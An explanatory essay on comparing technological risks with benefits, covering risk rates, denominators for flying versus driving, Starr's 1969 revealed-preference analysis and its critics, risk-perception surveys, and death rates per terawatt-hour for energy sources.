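# Measuring the risk of technologies against their benefits, and building risk indicators for AI

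## What does it mean to measure risk against benefit?

Risk-benefit measurement compares the harm a technology causes with the good it does. Road agencies count deaths per mile driven, energy analysts count deaths per unit of electricity, and drug regulators weigh side effects against cures. The engineer Chauncey Starr published an early comparison across technologies in 1969, and the approach has since spread through transport planning, insurance and environmental regulation. Researchers and insurers are now trying to make similar comparisons for artificial intelligence, for example by dividing the number of recorded AI incidents by a measure of AI use. The calculations require only division and subtraction, and most of the disagreement is about which harms to count, what to divide them by, and whether to use a ratio at all.

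### Harm, exposure and rate

Harm is damage to something people value, such as a death, an injury or a loss of money. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as an icy step outside a front door. Suppose that in one winter the step has a 1 in 100 probability of causing a fall that costs $5,000, and a 1 in 10,000 probability of causing one that costs $1 million. The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability (Σ pᵢLᵢ). Here it is $50 plus $100, or $150 a winter. Two thirds of that comes from the $1 million fall, which the household will almost certainly never experience, so an estimate based on its past winters would probably be far too low.

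The same ice outside a post office will injure more people because more people walk over it. Exposure is the amount of activity during which harm could occur, such as steps crossed, miles driven, hours flown, or messages sent. Harm divided by exposure is the risk rate. If 20,000 people cross the post office step and two of them fall, the rate is 1 fall per 10,000 crossings, which can be meaningfully compared with the rate at the house. Rates are unstable when exposure is small. The International Railway Safety Council, in its *Safety Statistics*, warns that Greek railways appear dangerous partly because so few trains run there that a handful of deaths changes the rate substantially.

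Analysts often measure the risk of death in micromorts. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?*, a compilation of US government data, puts the 2023 death rate in cars and trucks at 0.53 per 100 million passenger miles. At that rate, about 190 miles of driving carries a risk of one micromort.

To compare deaths with money, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), now puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This equals 100,000 people each paying $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, or $14.20 per micromort. The figure applies to small changes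 in risk and does not measure what a person would accept to die. Economists infer such values from surveys or from the extra pay that dangerous jobs attract, and estimates based on pay are accurate only to the extent that workers know the risks of their jobs.

The department's value was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen since because the department adjusts it for prices and real incomes. A series that expresses deaths in dollars would therefore have risen by 56 percent between 2012 and 2025 even if the same number of people had died every year.

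### Ratio and net benefit

A risk rate describes how dangerous an activity is while people are doing it. A risk-benefit ratio divides the harm by a measure of the activity's benefit, such as units of electricity or dollars of revenue. Net benefit is the gains minus the harms, with both expressed in the same unit, usually money. In transport it is easy to confuse a risk rate with a risk-benefit ratio, because a mile travelled is both the exposure and, more or less, the benefit.

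None of these is the total amount of harm, which can move in the opposite direction. Suppose a drone delivery service makes 1 million deliveries in its first year and injures 10 people. Five years later, it makes 5 million deliveries and injures 30. The rate fell from 10 injuries per million deliveries to 6, but the number of people injured tripled. Total harm is the rate multiplied by exposure, here the number of deliveries, so it grows whenever exposure grows by a larger factor than the rate shrinks.

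The same pattern is milder on American roads. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports that the death rate fell from 1.15 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2015 to a projected 1.10 in 2025. Deaths still rose from 35,484 to 36,640, because people drove about 8 percent more. Between 2019 and 2020, deaths rose by 7 percent but the rate rose by 21 percent, because Americans drove much less in the first year of the pandemic. The number of deaths is more useful for planning hospital beds, while the rate is more useful for working out what had happened to driving.

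The ratio of harm to gain and the net benefit can also rank technologies in opposite orders. Suppose technology A produces $100 million of gains a year and $1 million of harm, and technology B produces $1 billion of gains and $50 million of harm. B does five times as much harm per dollar of gain, but its net benefit is $950 million, against $99 million for A. Which comparison to use depends on whether A could replace B. If A could grow tenfold at the same ratio, it would produce B's gains with only $10 million of harm, and the ratio would be the right comparison. If A and B do different jobs, B's worse ratio is no reason to give it up.

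Net benefit can't settle the complaint about rising totals. Write B for gains, H for harms and q for the ratio H/B, so that net benefit is B(1 − q). If H rises while q falls, B must also rise. As long as gains exceed harms, net benefit then rises too, however many more people the technology hurts. The additional people hurt may not be the ones who receive the additional gains, and subtracting society's total harms from its total gains leaves that out. Barry Commoner, Brian Wynne and other critics of quantitative risk assessment have made a broader version of this objection, that the calculations ignore differences in kind between risks, including differences in who bears them.

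Calculating net benefit also requires a price for every harm and benefit. Road deaths are simple to price. At $14.2 million per death, 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles comes to about 16 cents a mile. Counting only deaths, driving has a net benefit if the average vehicle mile is worth more than 16 cents beyond what it costs in fuel and wear. Most people would guess that it is. Injuries, pollution and the value of the trip itself are harder to price, and an analyst who cannot price them will usually use a ratio instead.

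### Flying and driving

The choice of denominator can change the answer. Per mile, flying is far safer than driving. USAFacts gives 0.003 deaths per 100 million passenger miles for US air travel in 2023, against 0.53 for cars and trucks, a ratio of about 177 to 1. This comparison slightly favours cars, because the air figure includes small air taxis, which accounted for 72 percent of US air travel deaths between 2003 and 2023. For the European Union in 2019, the International Railway Safety Council gives 0.08 deaths per billion passenger kilometres for airlines and 2.52 for car occupants, or about 31 to 1.

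The year 2025 is a harder test because it was a bad one for American airlines. Sixty-four people died aboard PSA Airlines flight 5342, according to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026), which relays figures from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. US airlines carried 972 million passengers that year, based on the monthly counts in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *December 2025 U.S. Airline Traffic Data Down 2.6%*. US drivers averaged 2.44 trips, 60.4 minutes of driving and 31.1 miles a day in 2024, according to a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025). The average trip was therefore about 13 miles long, at 31 miles an hour.

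| Deaths, United States | Airlines, 2025 (that crash alone) | Cars and trucks | Driving compared with flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per billion passenger km | 0.05 | 3.3 | 66 times as high |
| Per billion hours | 33 | 164 | 5 times as high |
| Per billion trips | 66 | 68 | about equal |

The airline column uses two approximations. Dividing 773 billion air passenger miles in 2023 by that year's 942 million passengers gives an average flight of about 820 miles, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same flights. The hourly figure assumes two hours in the aircraft. The driving column combines the 2023 death rate with the 2024 travel habits. None of this affects the airline figure per trip, which is 64 divided by 972 million.

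Deaths per trip equal deaths per mile multiplied by miles per trip. The average flight is about 64 times as long as the average drive, which cancels nearly all of flying's advantage per mile. The airline figures also count boardings, so a traveller who changes planes is counted twice. Even if only one traveller in ten changes planes, the risk per complete journey by air is higher than the risk per drive. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reports 65 deaths per billion airline passengers worldwide in 2024 and 78 in 2025, compared with 68 per billion American car trips. World airlines and American roads are not a fair match, but the figures suggest that the risks per trip are similar.

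The death rate rose from 65 to 78 per billion in 2025, even though flying became safer by other measures. ICAO counted 85 accidents that year, down from 95, and 4 fatal accidents, down from 10. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people. Without that accident, the rate would have been about 26 per billion. With so few fatal accidents, a single year's death rate depends mostly on whether a full airliner happened to crash that year. Analysts of rare disasters therefore also draw F-N curves, which show how often accidents kill N or more people. IATA (2026) reports a five-year average alongside the annual figures. It was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

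For someone who has to get to a city 820 miles away, the right denominator is distance. The drive carries about 4.3 micromorts at the average US rate, and the flight carries 0.07 even in the bad year. At the Transportation Department's value, those risks are worth roughly $62 and $0.93 respectively. A rate per hour suits a comparison of occupations, such as flying and driving for a living. A rate per trip suits an insurer selling cover by the journey, or a nervous passenger who wants to know the odds of surviving the flight. A rate per trip is a poor guide to choosing between flying and driving, because a 13-mile drive is not a substitute for a flight across the country.

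Even with the denominator settled, the two rates have to count the same kinds of deaths and miles. In *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, Evans, Frick and Schwing objected to the figures risk communicators then quoted, 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air and 24 by road, because the air figure counted passenger deaths per passenger mile, while the road figure counted all deaths, including pedestrians, per vehicle mile. That mistake is still easy to make. NHTSA's headline rate for 2023 is 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, more than double the 0.53 for people inside cars and trucks. Part of the difference comes from occupancy, which averaged 1.5 people per trip according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *In 2022 the Average Number of Occupants Per Trip for Household Vehicles* (2024). Much of the rest comes from deaths outside cars, on foot or on motorcycles.

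Evans and colleagues also objected that drivers who might otherwise fly use rural Interstate highways, not average roads, and that risk varies widely with the driver, the car and the driving. Both objections apply to the 4.3 micromorts above, which is probably too high for a careful driver on an Interstate, but neither seems likely to close a gap of 66 to 1.

### Indices and how to test them

Deaths are easy to define, and rich countries count them well. When no single count is enough, analysts often build a composite index by rescaling several data series to a common range and averaging them into one number. University league tables, for example, combine graduation rates, staff numbers and research output in this way.

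An index can include both lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened, and the data often arrive late. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* gives 7,770 deaths for January to March 2026, but that is a statistical projection, and final counts can take up to two years. A leading indicator is meant to change before the harm occurs, as a tyre's tread wears down before the car skids. ICAO's audits of national aviation authorities are meant to work this way, by checking whether each country has the laws, inspectors and expertise to oversee its airlines.

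A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, like a car running a red light through an empty junction. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Safety* pages list near midair collisions reported by pilots, and the most serious grade covers cases where only chance kept the aircraft apart. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so analysts have more of them to count.

An index can fail in several ways, each with its own test. One test is construct validity, which is whether the index measures what it is named for. A bathroom scale measures weight well but is a poor index of fitness. Counts of near collisions reported by pilots have the same problem, because they rise when aircraft fly closer together and also when pilots become more willing to report.

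A result is robust if it holds under reasonable changes in the data, the weights or the method. Suppose one town scores 0.9 for road safety and 0.3 for freedom from burglary, and another scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, the first town is safer, at 0.60 against 0.55. If burglary counts double, the second is safer, at 0.57 against 0.50. In the comparison of flying with driving, the ranking per kilometre is robust because it holds in good and bad years and on both sides of the Atlantic, while the ranking per trip changes with one crash.

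An index has predictive validity if it tends to move before the outcome it is meant to warn of. A barometer has it if its reading tends to fall before storms and not at other times. One year of data can't establish this for ICAO's audit score. The world average improved to 69 percent in 2025, while accidents fell and deaths rose, so the score looks like a good predictor of accidents but a bad predictor of deaths. A proper test would choose the outcome in advance, then compare each country's scores with its accidents in later years.

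## How were the risks and benefits of technologies first compared?

Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" in *Science* in September 1969. He wanted to know how much risk of death Americans accept in return for a technology's benefits. He used accident records and economic statistics for long-established activities, and assumed that people had been willing to accept the deaths they had put up with. Economists call this approach revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they do. The alternative is to survey people about their preferences, which are then called expressed preferences.

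### Starr's calculation

Starr needed to measure both the risk and the benefit of each activity. He measured risk in deaths per person-hour of exposure. Using hours let him compare skiing with electricity, which he could not have done using miles or trips.

Starr measured benefit in dollars a year per person involved. For voluntary activities, he used what the average participant spent. Electricity was harder, because a household's bill may be much less than the electricity is worth to it. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, explain that Starr estimated how much smaller the American economy would be without electricity. He used the correlation between energy consumption and national output, and assumed that 35 percent of the country's energy went into generating electricity. This gave a benefit of about $1,000 per person a year, almost a quarter of output per head.

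He then plotted risk against benefit on logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The voluntary activities included hunting, skiing, smoking and private flying. The involuntary ones were motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. A separate graph compared accident rates in mining with miners' hourly wages. Starr drew three tentative conclusions:

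- The risk people accept rises with roughly the third power of the benefit.
- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
- The death rate from disease seems to serve as a psychological yardstick for whether other risks are acceptable.

The third-power rule can be written R = kB³, where R is the accepted risk, B is the benefit and k is a constant. Doubling the benefit raises the accepted risk eightfold, and increasing it tenfold raises the accepted risk 1,000-fold. The ratio of risk to benefit is kB², so it quadruples each time the benefit doubles. If Starr was right, there is no single acceptable ratio of harm to benefit, and people will tolerate far more harm per dollar of benefit from a very useful technology than from a slightly usety one. Under the cubic rule, his 1,000-fold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks also means that an involuntary activity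 has to be ten times as beneficial as a voluntary one before people accept the same risk from it.

If 9 in every 1,000 people die of disease each year, the disease yardstick is about one death per million person-hours. Starr thought that the risk of motor travel had settled slightly below this rate and that, because so many people travelled by car, the level probably reflected a real judgement by society. American driving now causes about 0.16 deaths per million hours (the 164 per billion used in the comparison with flying). That is roughly a sixth of the assumed disease rate, so the risk had probably not settled when Starr observed it. An average disease rate is also an odd yardstick for an individual such as a skier, who is probably younger than most people who die of disease.

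### Refitting the same data

Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen, working in Vienna on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a systems research institute, were struck by how neat Starr's results were. They used a computer to fit curves to his data and found that risk rose in proportion to benefit raised to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones.

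Otway and Cohen also got a different result for mining. Starr had compared accidents with a miner's whole wage, but miners would be paid something even if mining were perfectly safe. Otway and Cohen estimated this basic pay at about $2.00 an hour in 1967 and subtracted it. The relationship between risk and the remaining pay was then close to a straight line. Suppose a miner's wage rises from $3 to $4. If risk grows with the cube of the whole wage, it rises to about 2.4 times its earlier level, while if it grows in proportion to the pay above $2, it doubles. These increases are fairly similar, so the exponent depends largely on how much basic pay the analyst subtracts.

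| Exponent | Where it comes from | Accepted risk if benefit doubles | Accepted risk if benefit rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mining, after subtracting basic pay | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1.8 | Voluntary activities, refitted | 3.5 times | 63 times |
| 3 | Starr's rule | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 6 | Involuntary activities, refitted | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

None of the new exponents deserves much confidence either. Otway and Cohen cite wage-setting manuals in which job hazards account for at most 10 percent of pay, or 30 cents of a $3 wage. Their straight line treats the whole dollar above basic pay as compensation for danger, so it probably includes pay for skill and other things. They also note that large coal mines generally paid more than small ones, even though the small mines had more accidents. Connolly and Mazur, who added other kinds of mining and more states to Starr's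 wage data, concluded that neither a third-power relationship "or any relationship" was justified.

The involuntary curve is weaker still. Starr assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without it, only three points remain, and moving any one of them changes the slope a great deal. Otway and Cohen showed that the electricity point could reasonably move by a factor of ten. Starr put the benefit of electricity at $1,000 per person, but the whole American electricity, gas and sanitary services industry had a gross product of $25 billion, or only about $100 per person even if all of it is credited to electricity. Otway and Cohen did not claim that either figure was correct. The lower one is closer to what people pay for electricity, while Starr's is an attempt to estimate what they would lose without it. Under a cubic rule, a tenfold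 difference in benefit means a 1,000-fold difference in accepted risk, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary activities.

The refit also undermines that gap. A constant factor of 1,000 requires parallel lines, but the refitted lines have slopes of 1.8 and 6, so they cross. Each time the benefit doubles, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 18, so a gap of 1,000 disappears once the benefit has risen a little more than fivefold. People may well accept more risk when they have chosen it and have some control over it, as Otway and Cohen also thought, but the data could not support an estimate of how much more.

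They also doubted the yardstick. Starr's graph showed more Americans travelling by car as driving became safer. But over the period when car use grew about sevenfold, disposable income per person grew about fourfold after inflation, so many people may have been waiting until they could afford a car, rather than waiting for the risk to fall.

### From tolerated to acceptable

Better data might have fixed the exponents. The inference from what people tolerated to what they find acceptable raises a different problem, which can be seen by writing out the steps:

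1. Accident records show how many deaths an activity caused.
2. People carried on with the activity, knowing roughly what it cost and what it gave them.
3. They therefore judged that the benefit was worth the risk.
4. Their preferences last long enough to guide decisions about new technologies.

This argument is attractive because it is based on real decisions. People buying a car have to choose between a safer model and a cheaper one, whereas in a questionnaire they could ask for perfectly safe cars at no cost. The argument also needs only statistics that governments already collect.

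Step 2 is the weakest because accident records show the actual risk, while people decide based on the risk they perceive, and the two can differ greatly. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones. Someone who takes up a dangerous hobby believing it is safe has not revealed that they accept the danger. The same misperceptions affect survey answers, but researchers can at least ask survey respondents what they think the risk is.

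An activity may be hard to define or to price. *Note on Starr's analysis*, a page in the papers of the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, raises the problem that danger is part of what people pay for when they seek thrills. A mountaineer, for example, might pay less to climb a perfectly safe mountain. It also discusses the difficulty of defining an activity whose costs and risks vary widely, such as driving or owning a gun. A single average for driving combines careful commuters with drunk teenagers, who have made very different choices.

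Lederberg made a more political objection in the *Washington Post* in January 1970. He argued that industry had treated the environment as a free good, although it was everybody else's property, and that the burden of risk from untried technologies should shift from the public to the people who profit from them. If he was right, some of the deaths in the historical record came from risks that the victims had no practical way to refuse. Treating those deaths as a revealed preference would base the standard for new technologies on an old injustice.

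Averages can hide how unevenly a risk is spread. Suppose a factory benefits a million people by $100 a year each, and its fumes kill ten people a year, all of them among the 1,000 who live next door. The average risk is 10 micromorts a year for $100, which many people might accept. But the neighbours face a 1 in 100 chance of death every year for the same $100. A graph of average risk against average benefit would leave out this higher risk.

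Lederberg's main example was nuclear power. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used this as a benchmark for a nuclear one. A hypothetical radiation accident would cause ten fatal cancers per million people, so a nuclear station near a million people could have one every two and a half years and cause four deaths a year on average, the same as a conventional station. Its owners could tolerate far fewer accidents, because they needed the station to last at least 30 years to recover their investment. Starr concluded that protecting the investment may often require more safety than the public demands.

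Lederberg replied that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and that the analysis left out fetal injuries and genetic mutations. Starr's conclusion depends on the number of cancers. With one accident every 30 years, five cancers per accident would average 0.17 deaths a year, far below the benchmark of four. Five hundred would average 17, more than four times the benchmark, and the owners' financial interest would no longer be enough to meet it. Lederberg added that he could reduce his own risk of electrocution by paying for safe wiring, but was "not sure where I could emigrate" to escape nuclear risk.

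Starr replied (1970) that Lederberg had missed the point. He said he had only described the balance that society had struck in the past, and had not tried to set standards or argue for nuclear power. He had also warned readers that the analysis was approximate and that deaths were only one of the social costs. He dismissed the comparison with household wiring because people use electricity at home in the same way whichever plant generates it, but he agreed that the comparison was relevant to the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks.

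This is a reasonable defence of the graphs as history, but it fits less well with the paper's assumption, quoted by Otway and Cohen, that past preferences are "sufficiently enduring to permit their use for predictive purposes". A purely historical description would not need that assumption. Using the graphs to decide how safe a new technology should be requires both the assumption and some reason to think that the old balance was fair.

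### Asking people

"How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs, 1978) surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, including members' husbands, on 30 activities and technologies, from food colouring to nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the survey with almost the same instructions, so the two sets of results can be compared.

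Some participants rated only the benefits to society and others only the risk of death. They ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest one a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that an item with twice the risk would get 20. Everyone then said whether the risk of each item was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives an acceptable risk. In the repeat survey, for example, the people who rated risk gave motor vehicles a score of 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable score was 50 ÷ 7.9, or 6.3.

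In 1978, half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, 40 percent that its risk was acceptable, and 10 percent that it could be riskier. This counts against revealed preference, because if tolerating a risk meant accepting it, nearly all the judgements would have been that the risk was acceptable. There was also little relationship between the current risks and benefits that people perceived in the activities.

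Starr's idea had more support when the researchers compared benefits with the risks that people said would be acceptable. More beneficial activities tended to have higher acceptable risks, with a correlation of 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among people who had rated benefits. Squaring these figures suggests that benefit accounted for only about 18 percent and 10 percent of the variation in acceptable risk.

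To find them, participants rated each risk on nine scales, including how voluntary, controllable, new, deadly and potentially catastrophic it was. The ratings fell into two groups. "Dread" covered risks that were catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and "unknown" covered those that were new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood. These explained much of what Starr had tried to explain with a single split between voluntary and involuntary risks. The repeat survey shows why that split was too simple:

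| Activity, 2013 ratings | Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | Calmly accepted (1) to dreaded (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.6 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Smoking | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Electric power | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 |

Starr had classed cars and airliners as involuntary, but these respondents put both on the voluntary side of the midpoint. They also tended to see involuntary risks as uncontrollable (the two ratings had a correlation of 0.80 across all 30 activities), so it is hard to tell whether people dislike having a risk imposed on them or being unable to control it.

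### What held up in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 75 who had clearly read the instructions. The rankings of the activities had barely changed in 35 years. Their rank correlation with the 1978 results was 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. Dread and uncertainty still explained the pattern.

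The earlier trade-off between benefit and acceptable risk did not reappear. The correlations were now slightly negative, at −0.19 and −0.12, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants judged the present risk acceptable in two thirds of cases, up from 40 percent. Many of the activities had become safer, which might explain the change, but the new participants were also more varied than the earlier group from the League of Women Voters.

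Noisy measurement may also be part of the reason. Participants wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer on average, but thought the risk of handguns, which they rated the riskiest item on the list, was about right. Most answers across the survey called for no change, so the large averages probably came from a few people who entered very large numbers. With only 33 people rating risk and 42 rating benefit, a few such answers could hide a real relationship. The surveys are good evidence of which risks people fear but weak evidence of how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber copied the 1978 list exactly, so their survey didn't cover computers, mobile phones or AI.

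Both surveys had one group of people rate risks and another rate benefits, which was sensible because a person's view of one tends to be related to their view of the other. Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994 that someone who sees a large benefit in a technology tends to see little risk in it, and they linked this to whether the person likes the technology overall. Suppose an admirer of nuclear power rates its benefit at 80 and its risk at 20, while an opponent rates both at 40. Their ratings differ by a factor of two on each scale, but their ratios of risk to benefit differ by a factor of four, because each person's attitude has affected both ratings.

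## What do the accident records of energy, transport and medicine show?

Accident records measure the harm itself, whereas the surveys measured how people feel about risk. Electricity is a convenient place to start because a unit of it is about equally useful whichever power station made it.

### Deaths per terawatt-hour

Deaths from energy production are usually compared per terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours, or roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. For nuclear power, Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* adds 433 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,314 from Fukushima and divides the total by the 96,876 TWh that the world's reactors produced between 1965 and 2021. The result is 0.03 deaths per TWh. The same calculation for hydropower, with about 176,000 deaths in dam accidents and 138,175 TWh, gives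 1.3.

The wind and solar rates come from Sovacool and colleagues, who searched academic databases and news reports for accidents that happened between 1990 and 2013. Their count includes helicopter collisions with turbines, drownings at offshore sites, and a water tank that burst during a test at a solar factory.

Deaths from air pollution have to be estimated rather than counted, because a doctor cannot tell which heart attacks a power station caused. In *Electricity generation and health*, Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated them using methods from European studies that follow each fuel from the mine to the chimney. An analyst estimates the emissions, models where the wind carries them, and works out how many deaths the extra pollution causes.

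The last step commonly estimates the deaths a power station causes each year as D(1 − e^(−bx)), where D is all deaths in the area, x is the fine-particle pollution the station adds, and b is how strongly mortality responds to that pollution. Masse reports in *Sanitary energy costs* that each extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air raises mortality by 7 to 14 percent. In a town with 1,000 deaths a year, a station that adds 1 microgram per cubic metre therefore causes 7 to 13 of them, a nearly twofold range that comes from uncertainty about b alone.

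The table shows how much the figures depend on air pollution. The last two columns come from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre. Its database covers severe accidents since 1970, mostly those that killed at least five people. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries.

| Deaths per TWh | Accidents and air pollution | Air pollution left out | Severe accidents, OECD | Severe accidents, elsewhere |
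|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.07 (without China) |
| Oil | 18.4 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| Biomass | 4.6 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Gas | 2.8 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0003 | 1.2 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 0.02 | – | – |

The fossil fuel figures that exclude pollution come from a breakdown of Markandya and Wilkinson's rates by Sauvons Le Climat (2023), a French climate association. The biomass figure is Sovacool's, as reported in *The Use of Biomass for Electricity Generation*, a review that notes he used only English-language documents. Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020), the chart that presents the combined rates, still relied on the same studies in May 2026, so its wind and solar rates don't cover the years since 2013.

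Air pollution accounts for more than 99 percent of coal's deaths. If pollution deaths are excluded, hydropower becomes the most dangerous source by a factor of ten, and gas goes from about 140 times as deadly as solar to equally deadly. Pollution tends to kill older people, and Masse's summary assumes that each such death shortens a life by five years. Even if each death in a mining accident shortens a life by 40 years, pollution still accounts for about 96 percent of the years lost to coal. Excluding pollution is therefore hard to defend in a comparison of total harm, though it makes sense for an engineer who wants to know which plants and mines have accidents.

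Coal's rate is probably too low, because it describes European power stations, which have good pollution controls, and uses older estimates of pollution's health effects. Our World in Data calculates that the 2007 rates imply 280,000 deaths a year worldwide from fossil-fuel electricity, while newer research suggests 1.1 to 2.55 million. On that basis, coal would cause 93 to 224 deaths per TWh. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023) used individual death records from Medicare, the American health programme for older people, and attributed about 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020 to particles from coal plants.

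The nuclear rate depends on different judgements. About 84 percent of the deaths counted come from Fukushima, and Masse attributes them to the evacuation rather than to radiation. The rate also leaves out most of the cancers that Chernobyl may eventually cause. The Paul Scherrer Institute estimates 9,000 to 33,000 of these, assuming that even tiny doses carry some risk, plus about 600 from Fukushima. Including them raises the nuclear rate to between 0.12 and 0.37, which is several times the rates for wind and solar but far below the rate for gas.

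Occupational disease could also raise the nuclear death rate. More than 10,000 uranium miners have died of lung cancer since 1946, most of them in East Germany. Adding 10,000 deaths would more than quadruple the rate, to 0.13. But much of that uranium went into weapons, and some of the miners would have developed lung cancer anyway. Masse attributes only about 60 of 211 lung cancer deaths among French uranium miners to their exposure.

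Hydropower's two rates are nearly the same by coincidence. Our World in Data counts 171,000 deaths from a single dam failure, at Banqiao in China in 1975. The institute counts 30,069 deaths from all dam accidents outside the OECD, but divides them by a much smaller amount of electricity. Dividing the institute's count by Our World in Data's global output would give a rate of 0.2. Without Banqiao, Our World in Data's rate would be 0.04, about the same as wind.

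A technology's death rate also depends on the size of accident that analysts count. In *Comparative Accident Risk Assessment of Energy System Technologies for the Energy Transition*, Spada and Burgherr (2023) found 57 fatal wind accidents in OECD countries, which killed 61 people. Only about 5 percent of those accidents killed five or more people, so Spada and Burgherr scaled wind's death rate down to 5 percent to compare it with fossil fuels. This treats the 61 deaths as about three. They modelled severe nuclear accidents instead of counting them, and found that nuclear power had the worst possible accident but that the newest reactors had the lowest average death rate.

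In *Environmental co-benefits and adverse side-effects of alternative power sector decarbonization strategies*, Luderer, Pehl and colleagues (2019) counted only the effects of normal operation, leaving out dam failures, mining accidents and meltdowns. In *Health, Economy, and Environment*, Gohlke, Hrynkow and Portier (2008) added deaths from climate change, which raised coal's death toll for one year by about 12 percent.

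Changing the boundary of an analysis cannot make up for missing records. Spada, Burgherr and Hirschberg, in *Comparative Assessment of Severe Accidents Risk in the Energy Sector*, analysed Chinese coal separately because too many of its accidents before 1994 were unreported. Between 1994 and 1999, severe accidents in the Chinese coal industry killed about 0.7 people per TWh, 39 times the OECD rate.

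Coal and oil are more dangerous than nuclear, wind and solar power under every reasonable way of accounting for air pollution. The order among nuclear, wind and solar depends on a few judgements about what to include, and Our World in Data warns against reading much into it.

### Inhaber and the risk of windmills

Herbert Inhaber, a scientific adviser at Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board, published a comparison in 1978 in which he rated wind and solar power far more dangerous than nuclear power. He added up the working days lost to death, injury and disease at each stage, from making the steel to running the plant, and divided by the energy produced. His upper estimates were 822 lost days per megawatt-year for wind and 10.1 for nuclear power.

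Inhaber had good reason to count the steel, because wind and sunlight are spread thinly, so collecting them takes a lot of equipment, and people get hurt making it. But John Holdren, a Berkeley physicist who became his chief critic, accused him of double counting, misreading his sources and treating technologies inconsistently.

The largest dispute about boundaries was over backup power. Inhaber assumed that a wind or solar plant would need another supply for about a quarter of the time, and chose coal, the riskiest source on his list. In *Errors in a Risk Assessment of Renewable Resources*, Rogers and Templin (1980) calculated that the coal backup made up 64 percent of the risk he attributed to wind, 75 percent for solar panels and 86 percent for solar thermal plants. Coal also had its own entry in the comparison, so adding the entries together to get the risk of a whole grid would count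 the same harm to miners twice.

A fair comparison might include backup for wind power, because a hospital needs a reliable supply even on a still night. Rogers and Templin replied that the wind plants engineers were then designing would feed existing grids and save fuel when the wind blew. On that view, a windmill reduces coal use, and an analyst should credit it with the deaths this prevents. Both sides could be right at different times, because a grid with a few windmills can rely on its existing power stations, while one that runs mostly on wind needs storage or backup.

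Counting backup explains only part of Inhaber's high figure for wind. Removing the backup lowers the figure from 822 days to roughly 300, before adjusting for the electricity the backup supplied. Rogers and Templin got 11 days by also correcting the inputs. They found that Inhaber had overestimated materials by a factor of 100 and maintenance by a factor of about ten, because he had used figures for tiny windmills to describe a large one.

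His solar heating system had a steel water tank about ten times too large for its collectors. When Rogers and Templin recalculated the risk for a better design in a sunnier city, it fell from 103 days to 6.2, below that of nuclear power. They did this to show how easily the ranking could change. They did not believe the new figures either, because they did not trust the rest of the analysis.

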